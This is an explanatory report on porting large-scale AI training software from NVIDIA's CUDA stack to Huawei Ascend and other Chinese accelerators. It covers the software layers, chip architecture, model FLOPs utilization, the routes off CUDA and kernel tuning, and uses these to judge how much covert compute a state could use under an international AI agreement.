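# Porting large-scale AI training software to domestically made accelerators

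## What NVIDIA's software does and what replaces it

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, called AI accelerators, and several layers of software that turn a description of the model into instructions for those chips. Developers have trained almost all large models on accelerators from the American company NVIDIA, which they program using CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for its own chips, and the libraries and tools built on it. CUDA does not run on domestic accelerators, meaning AI chips that a state designs and makes under its own control. A state that wants to train on such chips has to port the software, which means finding or writing a replacement for every layer. The best-documented port is China's, to Huawei's Ascend chips.

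The quality of that port matters to anyone who must verify an international agreement limiting AI training. If a state joined such an agreement but hid some of its domestically made chips from inspectors, its software would affect how much of this covert compute's rated computing power it could use for training.

Several proposals for agreements depend on the answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the individual additions and multiplications that make up training) and have inspectors monitor runs above 10²². Inspectors can enforce such limits only on chips they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task from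 checking declared ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists covert state projects with secret data centers as one of the three main kinds of violator.

Satellites reliably detect such sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to Koopmanschap and Barten in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They expect that as violations require less computation, detecting hidden capacity will be the first part of verification to fail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of looking for the buildings. That works best when a few foreign suppliers make all the chips. A state that makes its own accelerators also holds the production records, so inspectors may get only a rough count of missing chips.

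### One training step, layer by layer

Training a language model means repeating one step many times. Each step starts with a batch of text split into word fragments called tokens. In the forward pass, the chips compute the model's predictions layer by layer. In the backward pass, they go through the layers in reverse order and compute gradients, which give the direction in which a small change to each parameter would reduce the error. Chips that worked on different parts of the batch then exchange and sum their gradients, and the optimizer uses the sums to adjust the parameters. Most of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the rest is simpler operations on long rows of numbers.

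Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is CANN, which bundles a runtime, an operator library, a compiler and a communication library. The components of the two stacks correspond as follows.

| Layer | Job in the training step | NVIDIA | Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Describes the model, derives the backward pass, divides the work among chips | PyTorch with Megatron-LM | PyTorch through torch_npu, with MindSpeed; or MindSpore |
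| Compiler | Merges operations and generates code for the chip | TorchInductor, Triton, CUDA compiler | Graph Engine, BiSheng compiler |
| Kernel library | Supplies ready-made programs for single operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | CANN operator library |
| Kernel language | Lets engineers write what the library lacks | CUDA C++, Triton | AscendC |
| Communication library | Exchanges gradients and other data among chips | NCCL | HCCL |
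| Runtime and driver | Allocates memory, launches work, keeps it in order | CUDA runtime and driver | CANN runtime and driver |

Researchers work directly with only the top layer. PyTorch is the Python library that most of them use to write their models, and Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's framework for spreading a large model over many chips. On Ascend, a team can keep PyTorch by adding an adapter called torch_npu. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) describes this adapter as mapping PyTorch's basic operators onto kernels in CANN. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the chip, such as a matrix multiplication. MindSpeed, Huawei's adaptation of Megatron-LM, then divides the work among the chips. The team can instead rewrite the training program in MindSpore, Huawei's own framework.

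At this level, porting can look like almost no work. *Intern Lumina U2* (2026) describes a model for understanding and generating images that was trained entirely on Ascend. The training code imports one torch_npu module before any model code, and that module redirects every PyTorch call meant for CUDA to the Ascend runtime, so the CUDA references in the model files did not have to change.

The same team had to rebuild some of the lower-level code. The NVIDIA version of their model relied on a fused kernel, which performs several operations in a row without sending the intermediate results back to main memory. That kernel was written in Triton, a Python-like language for kernels, and the team rebuilt that part of the model using a grouped matrix multiplication that torch_npu provides. Huawei lists Triton among the third-party languages that its BiSheng compiler supports, so Triton kernels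 are not ruled out, but a kernel that compiles won't necessarily run fast, for reasons that lie in the chip.

The compiler layer affects how much of this hand work a team needs to do. PyTorch can send operations to the chip one at a time, or it can capture a sequence of them as a graph for a compiler to optimise. On NVIDIA chips, TorchInductor compiles the graph and generates new kernels at run time. On Ascend, the Graph Engine converts the graph into an intermediate form, AscendIR, and compiles that for the device, according to CANN's *GE Architecture Introduction*. Yu found no equivalent to TorchInductor's run-time kernel generation in the software he used. Kernels came from the library or were compiled in advance, and anything these did not cover fell back to running one operation at a time. Yu was only running trained models. Training, if anything, relies more on the library, because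 each operation also needs a kernel for the backward pass.

The framework calls a communication library to sum the gradients across chips. This is a collective operation, a data exchange in which a whole group of chips takes part. NVIDIA's library for this is NCCL and Huawei's is HCCL. The optimizer update that follows involves no large matrix multiplication. The chip reads each parameter and its gradient, does a little arithmetic and writes the result back, so memory speed limits how fast the update runs.

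### The Ascend chip as a programmer sees it

An Ascend chip uses separate cores for matrix arithmetic and other work. Each AI core, the chip's basic unit, has one cube core for multiplying blocks of matrices and two vector cores for element-by-element work such as normalisation, sums and activation functions. The Ascend 910C, the chip behind Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, has two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. *Ascend to Science* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 AI cores and 64 gigabytes of main memory per die, with peak rates of 378.9 TFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) for the cube cores in the 16-bit format FP16 and 11.8 TFLOP/s for the vector cores in 32-bit arithmetic. Work that cannot use the cube cores therefore runs at most at about a thirtieth of the peak FP16 rate.

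Both kinds of core compute on data in small on-chip buffers, not directly on main memory. A vector core uses the Unified Buffer. *ENEC* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives its typical size as 192 kilobytes, which holds about 98,000 16-bit numbers, whereas a single 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix has 67 million. The cube core has its own buffers: L1, then L0A and L0B for the two inputs and L0C for the result. Separate circuits called memory transfer engines move data between these levels of memory, but only when the program explicitly instructs them to. Transfers on the same engine run one at a time, while different engines run in parallel (*Ascend-SpMM*, 2026). A fast kernel keeps the transfer engines and the arithmetic units busy at the same time.

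Moving data between the two kinds of core also takes time. In the first Ascend 910 and early versions of the 910B, the cube could pass results straight to the vector unit. Huawei removed that path in the design now in general use, according to *NeutronSparse* (2026), so the data have to travel through memory that both cores share. This matters for attention, the operation a language model uses to relate the tokens of a text to one another, because it alternates matrix products with vector work.

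The Ascend 910C can come close to its rated peak when the software suits it. Xue and colleagues measured a large dense matrix multiplication at about 324 TFLOP/s on the chip, 85.5% of peak. Multiplying a matrix by a single vector, where the chip does little arithmetic for each number it fetches, reached only 0.7 to 1.5 TFLOP/s. They were studying scientific computing, but dense matrix multiplication is the same operation in AI training. It dominates the work there, and a training step loses time in the other operations.

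### Why CUDA code does not carry over directly

In CUDA, NVIDIA's programming model, the programmer writes what one lightweight thread does to one or a few elements, and the chip runs thousands of copies in groups of 32 that execute in lockstep. When one group has to wait for data, the hardware switches to another, and automatic caches handle much of the memory traffic. Both features considerably improve the performance of a mediocre kernel.

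Yang and colleagues describe an Ascend core as behaving more like a single heavyweight thread. In AscendC, the C++ programming model for Ascend kernels, the programmer cuts the data into tiles that fit the buffers and writes a pipeline that copies each tile in, computes on it and copies the result out. Queues record which tile is ready for which stage. To hide the transfer time, the programmer alternates between two buffers, so that one fills while the core works on the other. *AgenticCANN* (2026) describes this technique as part of the basic pattern. *AscendCraft* (2026) adds that different blocks of the chip may need explicit synchronisation.

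*CANNBot-CAKE* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Huawei paper, points out that an Ascend operator therefore has two parts. A tiling program on the host processor decides how to partition and move the data, and a kernel on the device schedules the computation. Each part's performance depends on the other. Tiles that are too large do not fit, and tiles that are too small leave the cube idle between transfers.

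Xue and colleagues match elements of the two systems: a CUDA thread block corresponds to an AI core, shared memory to the on-chip buffers, and a Tensor Core instruction to a cube instruction. But they conclude that efficient code often needs restructuring for the chip, and that translating the source line by line is not enough.

Attempts at direct ports support this, at least for workloads with irregular branching or memory access. Yang and colleagues ported a well-known compression algorithm from CPUs and GPUs to an Ascend 910B2 and got exceptionally low throughput. The algorithm had to take a different branch for each element and write results to irregular addresses, and the chip's vector cores could do neither efficiently. *Ascend-RaBitQ* (2026) reports a related problem with similarity search, which finds the nearest matches in a large database. Existing programs relied on caches to handle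 irregular memory access, so its developers had to stage the data by hand.

These are close to worst cases, because most of a training step is regular matrix work, which the chip was designed for. Some of the work is irregular, though, especially in models that send different tokens to different parts of the network.

Huawei has since moved somewhat closer to NVIDIA's model. On the new Ascend 950, each vector core can also run up to 2,048 threads in groups of 32. Pan and colleagues describe a mode in which engineers write kernels much as they would in CUDA, and use it for operations with scattered, data-dependent memory access. The cube cores keep the 910B's instructions. Older chips don't benefit from the change.

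### Dividing a model among chips

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which passes through one shared expert and a few chosen from 256 others (Tan, 2025, *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models*). This design reduces computation but not memory use. A common training recipe keeps about 16 bytes per parameter, including gradients and the optimizer's records. For 671 billion parameters, that comes to 10.7 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 168 Ascend 910C dies before they stored any intermediate results.

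So engineers have to split the model, and they combine four methods.

- **Data parallelism** gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. The groups sum their gradients at the end of the step.
- **Tensor parallelism** cuts individual matrices into pieces and places the pieces on different chips. The chips must combine partial results within every layer, which calls for very fast links.
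- **Pipeline parallelism** assigns successive layers to successive chips, which pass intermediate results down the line. Some chips stand idle while the line fills and empties.
- **Expert parallelism** places the experts of an MoE model on different chips. Every MoE layer then has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and bring the results back.

All four require the chips to exchange data, so the best mixture depends as much on the links between the chips as on the chips themselves. A plan that works well on an NVIDIA cluster may work poorly on an Ascend cluster.

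### From rated power to usable output

The standard measure of how well software uses a set of chips is model FLOPs utilization (MFU), the share of their peak arithmetic rate that goes into the computation the model requires:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOPs per token) ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip)

Training takes about six FLOPs per active parameter for each token. In the forward pass, each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes twice as many operations, because the chips must compute gradients for both the parameters and the values that flow between the layers. In an MoE model, the active parameters are those used to process a given token. Operations that the chips repeat to save memory do not count, since the model does not require them.

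*CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh et al., 2026) uses a more detailed version of this count. It leaves out the parameters of the embedding table, which the model looks up without multiplying, and adds a term for attention: 12 × layers × attention heads × size of each head × length of the text in tokens. For Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, with texts of 8,192 tokens, the attention term raises the total by more than a quarter. Two laboratories can therefore report different MFUs for identical performance, so a reader needs to know which count each one used.

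For example, suppose 1,000 Ascend 910C packages train a model with 37 billion active parameters, and the software lets the cluster process one million tokens per second. Each token requires 6 × 37 billion, or 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the useful rate is 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The peak rate is 2 × 378.9, or 758 TFLOP/s, per package and 7.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole cluster, which makes the MFU 29%. At that MFU, the cluster would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of the draft agreement in 52 days. It would take 15 days at its peak rate, and 104 days if the software achieved half the MFU.

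The draft counts chips by rated speed in H100-equivalents, each 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, and forbids clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that speed of operation matters more than any other property of a chip. This seems right for a legal limit, because an inspector can apply it without knowing anything about the owner's software. The limit is also cautious, since sixteen H100s would need two years at full rated speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. By this measure, the 1,000 packages in the example count as 766 H100-equivalents, whether the team using them has excellent kernels or has only just got PyTorch to start.

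Even the rated peak throughput takes some care to establish. Counting dies where a source counts packages gives an error of a factor of two. The name "910B" also covers several variants. Xue and colleagues list 20 AI cores, while the 910B2 that Yang and colleagues used has 24. Tan, who directs a software laboratory at Huawei, gives 300 PFLOP/s for the 384 chips of a CloudMatrix system, or 781 TFLOP/s each, about 3% more than the sum of the two dies above. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a quarter of the 80 TFLOP/s increase from the first Ascend 910 to the 910B appears to come from a change in how Huawei calculates the peak. An inflated peak lowers the MFU without changing the training speed. An analyst who combines an MFU from one source with a peak from another can therefore miscalculate the output, even if each number is correct by its source's definition.

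Software makes a larger difference than any of this. Pan and colleagues judge that kernel quality, not peak throughput, determines the performance of the whole system, and simple arithmetic supports this. If matrix multiplication ran at 85.5% of peak but filled only 60% of each step, the MFU could not exceed about 51%, however good the cube cores were. Software also makes a large difference on well-established hardware. Ding and colleagues compared training frameworks on identical hardware of this kind, using the best configuration they could find for each, and one ran up to three times slower than another.

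Analysts ultimately want to know usable output, the training computation that a chip stock delivers in a given period after all losses. MFU covers only the losses while a run is going, so it leaves out hours lost to crashes and restarts, and runs that never finish, as reportedly happened to DeepSeek on Ascend chips. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable MFU for a known workload on a known cluster as an open research problem in verification. With covert compute, the inspector knows neither the workload nor the cluster, and has to reason from what laboratories have openly achieved on the same chips.

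## Choosing a route off CUDA

A laboratory that leaves CUDA has to decide where in its software stack to make the switch. It can keep PyTorch and use an adapter to run it on the new chips, or move its training program to the chip vendor's own framework. It can buy chips whose software imitates a platform that PyTorch already supports. Or it can rewrite its kernels in a language that compiles for several makes of chip. The choice determines how much code the engineers have to rewrite, how much speed they lose, and whose help they need when something breaks. Laboratories can also combine routes. DeepSeek, for example, writes many of its kernels in a portable language and calls them from PyTorch.

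### Keeping PyTorch

An adapter requires the least rewriting, as the Intern Lumina U2 team found with torch_npu, but a team has to keep compatible versions of several layers of software, especially if it adds MindSpeed to train a large language model. MindSpeed follows Megatron-LM release by release, so Twinkle's *NPU (Ascend) Quick Start Guide*, the manual for an open-source training toolkit, pairs Megatron-LM 0.15.3 with the MindSpeed branch of the same number. VeOmni's *Get Started with Ascend NPU*, the guide to another training framework, treats PyTorch, torch_npu, CANN and the Ascend version of Triton as a single set. Users who want a combination that VeOmni's developers do not routinely test have to check it on their own hardware.

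These tested sets of versions soon fall behind newer software. In July 2026, VeOmni's main version moved to PyTorch 2.10, running on CANN 9.0. DeepSeek's *TileKernels*, a kernel library that gained Ascend support that September, needs PyTorch 2.13 and CANN 9.2. A VeOmni user who wanted those kernels would have had to leave the tested set.

New model designs take longer still. A model built from familiar operations runs on Ascend almost at once, but one with a new operation has to wait until somebody writes the kernel for it. VeOmni's table of supported models lists Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba, without reservations. According to the table, its successor, Qwen3.5, needs special Ascend kernels for Gated DeltaNet, and full tests on Ascend are pending. Gated DeltaNet replaces ordinary attention with a running summary of the text, so the model does not have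 to compare each token with every earlier one. The table lists two other models, one for video and one that combines text, images and sound, only as prototypes.

Other platforms have this problem too. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that DeepSeek V4 did not work well on NVIDIA's own inference engine, TensorRT-LLM, or on ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. But most laboratories still develop new designs on NVIDIA chips, so the first fast kernel for a new operation is usually written for those chips. A team using Ascend can write its own kernel or redesign the model to suit the chip.

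The slowdown depends on how much of each training step runs outside the kernels that Huawei has tuned. If a tenth of the time in a well-tuned step goes to operations for which Ascend lacks a good kernel, and the substitutes take five times as long, the step takes 40% longer even if everything else runs at full speed.

Compilation can recover some of this. Yu found nothing on Ascend that generated kernels at run time as TorchInductor does, but an extension now connects TorchInductor to AscendC. Developers used it in a port of DeepSeek V4 Flash published on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. They compiled only selected parts of the model, such as the normalisation and expert layers, which have a fixed sequence of mostly elementwise operations. Compiling larger regions would have triggered recompilation too often. The port was for inference, so it did not have to compile a backward pass.

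This route leaves the developer dependent on Huawei for everything below PyTorch. Huawei has also sent teams of engineers to Baidu, Tencent and iFlytek to port CUDA training code and keep it running, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI. The developer still relies on PyTorch, which began at Meta, and on NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. Both are open source, so nobody can take away the current versions, though a state that lost access to future ones would have to maintain its own copies.

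### Moving to MindSpore

MindSpore removes the American projects from the stack, but the team has to rewrite almost everything above the kernels: the model, the data-loading code, the optimizer settings and the plan for dividing the work. It also has to convert existing model weights to the new format. Most other researchers publish new methods in PyTorch, so the team has to translate those too.

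Moving to MindSpore seems unlikely to increase speed enough to justify the work. MindSpore and torch_npu both run on CANN and use the same operator library, so a slow kernel is slow in either. MindSpore can pass the whole program to the compiler as a graph, but PyTorch users on Ascend can also capture graphs.

The tools used with Ascend also increasingly depend on PyTorch. VeOmni requires it. TileKernels does too, so a MindSpore team would have to write its own connections to DeepSeek's kernels. Huawei seems to accept this. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* lists closer integration with PyTorch among the aims of Huawei's software strategy, along with work on ONNX, a common format that lets models trained on other chips run on Ascend.

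MindSpore makes the developer dependent on a single company for the chip, the libraries and the framework. This may be an advantage for a state that controls or trusts that company. But most laboratories already have years of PyTorch code, and would have to give up much of that work to switch.

### Chips that imitate another platform

Some Chinese chip designers make their software resemble a platform that developers already use. Hygon's software, for example, imitates AMD's ROCm. PyTorch has long supported ROCm, and its ROCm version accepts the same calls that programs use for NVIDIA chips, so in principle a team does not have to rewrite any code.

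*JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes how an image generator was trained on 224 Hygon K100 chips, four in each of 56 Sugon servers. The model, released in June 2026, generates images from Chinese text and is small enough to run on a phone. Each chip is rated at 196 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so the cluster's rated speed was about that of 44 H100s.

The team started from a PyTorch environment that the vendor supplied and had to upgrade it to work with current libraries for training image models. They then found that several operators gave inaccurate results or had no working backward pass. This affected the gradients for their training method, Rectified Flow, which trains a model to turn random noise into an image along a nearly straight path. Engineers from Sugon helped them patch the operators one by one, and the team checked the gradients through the whole model before considering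 the software stable.

An operator without a backward pass stops the program, which alerts the team to the problem, but an inaccurate operator may let training continue with wrong gradients. Compatibility with PyTorch calls does not prevent this, because the same calls can run different kernels.

Code that carries over to a compatible platform may still need optimising for speed, because its earlier tuning was for another chip. The team had to optimise some types of attention and separable convolution (a way of applying filters to an image that takes less computation) for the K100.

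Communication was the bottleneck in scaling to 56 servers. JuZhou's main network has 385 million parameters, which fit easily on one chip, so the team could use data parallelism and had to exchange only gradients. Even so, summing them across servers caused significant delays. In 16-bit format, the gradients come to about 0.8 gigabytes, and with the usual ring method each chip sends roughly twice that at every step. During the longest stage of training, each chip processed only 12 images between exchanges, so there was probably too little computation to overlap with the transfers and hide the delay.

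The servers' InfiniBand network reduced the delays because it can move data directly between machines' memories without involving their processors. The team also computed the text and image encodings in advance, so the accelerators did not have to repeat that work. The run is good evidence that this route works, but the team's account of the adaptation describes the resulting throughput as high without giving a figure, so it is poor evidence of how efficient the route is. The run also did not test the tensor, pipeline or expert parallelism that large language models need.

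A developer on this route depends on the chip vendor for fixes and, less directly, on the company whose platform the vendor imitates. When AMD changes ROCm, Hygon has to follow or let its own version diverge from it. The imitation also has the original's gaps, including slow support for new models.

### Writing kernels in a portable language

The remaining route is to work on the kernels themselves. On the day of DeepSeek's release for Ascend, the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) compared the available methods in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*. Hand-written CUDA can be the fastest, but it takes weeks of expert work and ties the code to NVIDIA. A vendor's library is fast for standard operations, but engineers cannot change a kernel's internals or merge it with neighbouring kernels. Triton makes kernels much easier to write, but their performance depends largely on the compiler, and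 Triton has weaker support on chips other than NVIDIA's.

TileLang gives the programmer some of that control back. A research group at Peking University developed the language on top of the open-source compiler TVM, and DeepSeek later used it in production. The programmer writes Python-like code that divides a large operation into tiles and specifies where each tile goes in the chip's memory. The compiler works out the transfers and synchronisation. One line of code can set up a three-stage pipeline of transfers and computation. According to 雷峰网, a matrix multiplication that takes more than 500 lines in CUDA takes about 30 in TileLang. TileLang suits Ascend well because AscendC programmers already have to control buffers and transfers explicitly.

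DeepSeek began publishing TileLang kernels alongside its CUDA kernels in September 2025, with V3.2-Exp. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek's new AI model debuts with support for China-native chips and CANN* reports that Huawei, Cambricon and Hygon supported that model from its first day. DeepSeek took a larger step on 30 September 2026, when it released Ascend versions of TileLang and five libraries. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*, quotes the company as saying that each component corresponds to one it had already published for NVIDIA chips.

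| Component | Job | What it replaces | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| TileLang for Ascend | Language and compiler for kernels | Hand-written AscendC | Training and inference |
| DeepGEMM | Matrix multiplication | Matrix kernels in CANN's operator library (cuBLAS on NVIDIA) | Training and inference |
| DeepEP | Sends tokens to the chips that hold their experts and returns the results | General-purpose exchanges in HCCL (NCCL on NVIDIA) | Training and inference |
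| TileKernels | MoE routing, conversion between number formats, other vector and memory work | Small library kernels or chains of separate PyTorch operations | Training and inference |
| FlashMLA | Sparse attention, which looks at only part of the text | Attention kernels in CANN's library | Mainly inference |
| DeepSelect | Picks the needed items out of large sets of data | Sorting and selection kernels in CANN's library | DeepSeek's statement does not specify |

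For three of the libraries, the last column is based on the NVIDIA versions. DeepSeek built the original DeepGEMM for both training and inference of its V3 and R1 models, according to datayuan's *DeepSeek announces open source DeepGEMM*. DeepSeek's *DeepEP* also covers both uses. The kernels in DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* handle prefill, in which a trained model reads a prompt, and decoding, in which it writes the answer one token at a time, but training also needs the backward pass of attention. TileKernels includes some backward kernels, and DeepSeek has used the whole library in its training.

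The company also told 杨 that every TileLang operator it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. This is the most important statement in the release for anyone estimating training capacity, but it covers only TileLang operators. TileLang supplied most of the operators for training the V4 models, and the rest need separate ports.

"Portable" code can still need different versions for different chips. TileKernels contains a separate back end for Ascend, which the library selects automatically when the program runs, despite the promise in Leiphone's article of one set of code for all chips. Researchers can call the same Python functions on either chip because engineers have written the kernels for both. In the DeepSeek V4 Flash port, the developers similarly had to replace the model's TileLang operators with Ascend versions. TileLang makes the second version much easier to write, and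 engineers can apply what they learned on one chip to the next. According to gmt8press' *Moore Thread TileLang-MUSA Day-0 supports DeepSeek-V4 all new TileKernels* (2026), the Chinese chip designer Moore Threads supported TileKernels on its own chips on the day DeepSeek V4 came out in April.

DeepSeek reports that the Ascend components come close to the hardware's limits in several important tests. If those tests are representative, this route loses the least speed of the four, at least for operations the libraries cover. It also requires the most to get started. DeepSeek and Huawei engineers worked together on the kernels and on a 128-chip system to run them, and few other laboratories could expect similar help.

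TileKernels supports only the Ascend 950, which went into mass production in early 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that Huawei had made 800,000 older Ascend chips in 2025 alone. The owners of a covert stock assembled before 2026 therefore could not use the library directly, but they could study its code and adapt the methods.

Developers who use TileLang also still depend on Huawei. TileLang wraps AscendC's low-level instructions. TileLang code can also be compiled through AscendNPU IR, Huawei's intermediate format for kernels, according to that format's documentation. Both routes require Huawei's compilers and drivers. But a later move to another Chinese chip would take less work, because it would start from TileLang code rather than AscendC.

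### Is Huawei's software mature?

Every route to Ascend ends in CANN, so its quality limits them all. Two well-informed groups have described it in nearly opposite terms.

On 26 July 2025, Blablová and Rahman called the software for Chinese chips "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable". Their evidence on CANN was mostly developers' comments, including complaints that it crashed often and connected to few other tools. They also found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. But NVIDIA's chips were also faster and available in larger numbers, so that figure is weaker evidence about software than it seems.

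On 21 October 2026, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) described Huawei's ecosystem as "already mature and well developed". Shan and Patel, who write for SemiAnalysis, based this view on their own benchmarks of an Ascend 950PR, on DeepSeek's September release and on a study of how DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash runs. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027.

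Some of the disagreement is due to timing. Blablová and Rahman wrote about the 910B and 910C before the Ascend 950 was a product and before DeepSeek had published any kernels for it. But in its later analysis, Epoch AI still put CANN years behind CUDA in 2026, citing DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend, in which the company could not complete a training run even with Huawei's engineers on site. Epoch AI also thinks CANN could catch up as Chinese laboratories that cannot buy enough NVIDIA chips move more work to Ascend, find its faults and help Huawei fix them. Shan and Patel describe essentially the same process and believe it is well under way.

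The two groups also looked at different tasks. A benchmark on one chip can show that a kernel is fast and that the compiler works, but not whether thousands of chips can train a model for two months. The 950PR is also an odd chip for judging training because, according to Epoch AI, Huawei designed it for prefill and gave it half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Shan and Patel acknowledge that Huawei has no frontier laboratory to prove what its chips can do.

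Even for inference, the record in 2026 is mixed. In mid-2026, the *Release notes* for vLLM Ascend, the Ascend version of a popular inference engine, listed a memory fault that made DeepSeek V4 Pro unstable or crash as memory use grew, and another fault that caused precision errors. Any large open-source project has such a list, so this only weakly supports Epoch AI's view. A better measure is how much effort a strong team needed. *Part 2* by AI Proem, a newsletter on the Chinese AI industry, reports a common belief in the market that DeepSeek delayed V4 by almost three months to make inference run properly on Huawei's stack; few of its competitors could spare that much time.

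The more favourable judgement therefore seems about right for kernels and inference on the Ascend 950, if the team is as good as DeepSeek's. Epoch AI's judgement is probably still the safer guide for older chips and ordinary teams. Neither group has shown that the new software can support a large training run. When DeepSeek published its tools, it still trained mainly on NVIDIA chips and, as 雷峰网 points out, would have to replace every call to cuBLAS and NCCL in its training code before it could switch. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that month that training on domestic chips was one of the company's biggest bets and had to succeed.

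## Rewriting and tuning the kernels

A port can give correct results and still run far slower than the chip allows. An extreme example is the port of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger of DeepSeek's V4 models, to AMD's MI355X chip for inference. On 25 April 2026, the day after the model's release, each chip generated 20.4 tokens per second. Twenty-six days after the release, each generated 2,256, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026). The hardware was the same, but developers had merged 31 performance changes, including 4-bit weights and a TileLang kernel for part of the attention. SemiAnalysis found that most of the published configurations for NVIDIA chips had worked on release day without major problems.

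*SLAI T-Rex* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, is the most detailed account of this kind of tuning for training on Ascend. The team post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Ascend 910C chips, taking the finished model and training it further on planning and scheduling problems. They updated all 1.6 trillion parameters. Post-training repeats the same step as the original training, so most of what they learned about kernels applies to both.

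The original open-source training recipe reached an MFU of 11.67%, and tuning raised this to 34.22%. On the 1,000-package cluster in the earlier example, that increase would cut the time for 10²⁴ FLOP from 131 days to 45.

The work went quickly. 金融界's *深圳国产芯片成功训练万亿级 AI 大模型* (2026) relayed an announcement from Shenzhen on 5 June, six weeks after the model's release, that the MFU had passed 30%. It names Huawei and the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology among the partners. The technical report credits 65 people, though some of them worked on the training data.

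### Where a training step loses time

Li and colleagues first profiled a step, recording how long each kernel ran and which of the chip's circuits it kept busy. They divide the time a step takes into four parts:

step time = computation + communication not hidden behind computation + pipeline bubbles + other idle time

Pipeline bubbles are periods when chips in a pipeline have nothing to work on. Only the first part can contain useful arithmetic, and much of that part may be spent moving data around on the chip.

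Communication took 52.2% of all kernel time, or 40.8 seconds summed over the profiled chips. Tensor and data parallelism accounted for 48.4% of that communication time. Pipeline parallelism took 36.7%, much of it spent waiting for an earlier stage to finish, a delay that faster links would not have shortened. Sending tokens to their experts and back took only 14.5%, which the team attributes to the fast links inside Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system.

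Computation took 39.8 seconds and 206,503 kernel launches. The largest items were these:

| Kernel | Job | Share of compute time | Launches | Average time (ms) | Arithmetic unit busy | Load engine busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseAttnSharedkvGrad | Backward pass of sparse attention | 16.86% | 224 | 27.6 | 9.5% | 21.3% |
| MatMulV3 | Ordinary matrix multiplication | 12.77% | 5,600 | 0.84 | 52.5% | 96.3% |
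| GroupedMatmul | Matrix multiplication in the experts | 9.50% | 1,344 | 2.59 | 86.8% | 96.2% |
| Cast | Converting numbers between formats | 6.02% | 40,063 | 0.055 | 5.7% | 89.7% |
| SparseLightningIndexerGradKLLoss | Backward pass of the attention indexer | 5.52% | 96 | 21.1 | 5.5% | 7.9% |
| Add | Adding two arrays | 5.40% | 16,579 | 0.119 | 14.0% | 93.4% |

Matrix multiplications took a third of the compute time. Since computation was only about half of all kernel time, the chips spent about a sixth of kernel time multiplying matrices. One would expect an MFU near 12% from such a profile.

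The slowest kernel is for a type of attention that DeepSeek introduced with the V4 models. Some layers compress the stored record of earlier text fourfold, and a small network called the lightning indexer picks the 1,024 most relevant entries for each token. Other layers compress the record 128-fold and use all of it (see the reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro*). This saves arithmetic, but the chosen entries lie at scattered addresses. In the backward pass, the kernel collects them, computes their gradients and writes the results back to the same addresses. It spends most of its time moving data and working out addresses, so the arithmetic units are idle about 90% of the time.

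Pre-training would use the same kernel. According to DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Flash used ordinary attention for the first trillion of its 32 trillion training tokens and sparse attention for the rest. V4-Pro switched somewhat later.

Cast and Add have a different problem. Each call does almost no arithmetic but reads a whole array from main memory and writes another one back. PyTorch generates huge numbers of these calls in eager execution, where it runs a model one operation at a time. One line of a formula can turn into a dozen kernels, and PyTorch's automatic backward pass adds more. In the profile, the 92 kernel types outside the nine largest together account for 140,357 launches and 32.88% of compute time.

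The number of launches can be misleading, though. In this profile, 58% of launches finished in under 20 microseconds but took only 2.2% of compute time. Most of the loss came from somewhat longer kernels that repeatedly moved large arrays in and out of memory.

### Changing the parallel layout

The team first changed how they divided the model among the chips. Each die had 64 gigabytes of memory, so a simple layout needed four-way tensor parallelism to fit the model, which meant a lot of communication in every layer.

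Li and colleagues gave the attention layers and the expert layers separate parallel layouts, a technique from Megatron-LM called parallel folding. They reduced tensor parallelism for attention to two-way, which reduced communication and gave the cube cores larger matrices to multiply. They kept each expert whole because splitting its smaller matrices would have made each multiplication less efficient.

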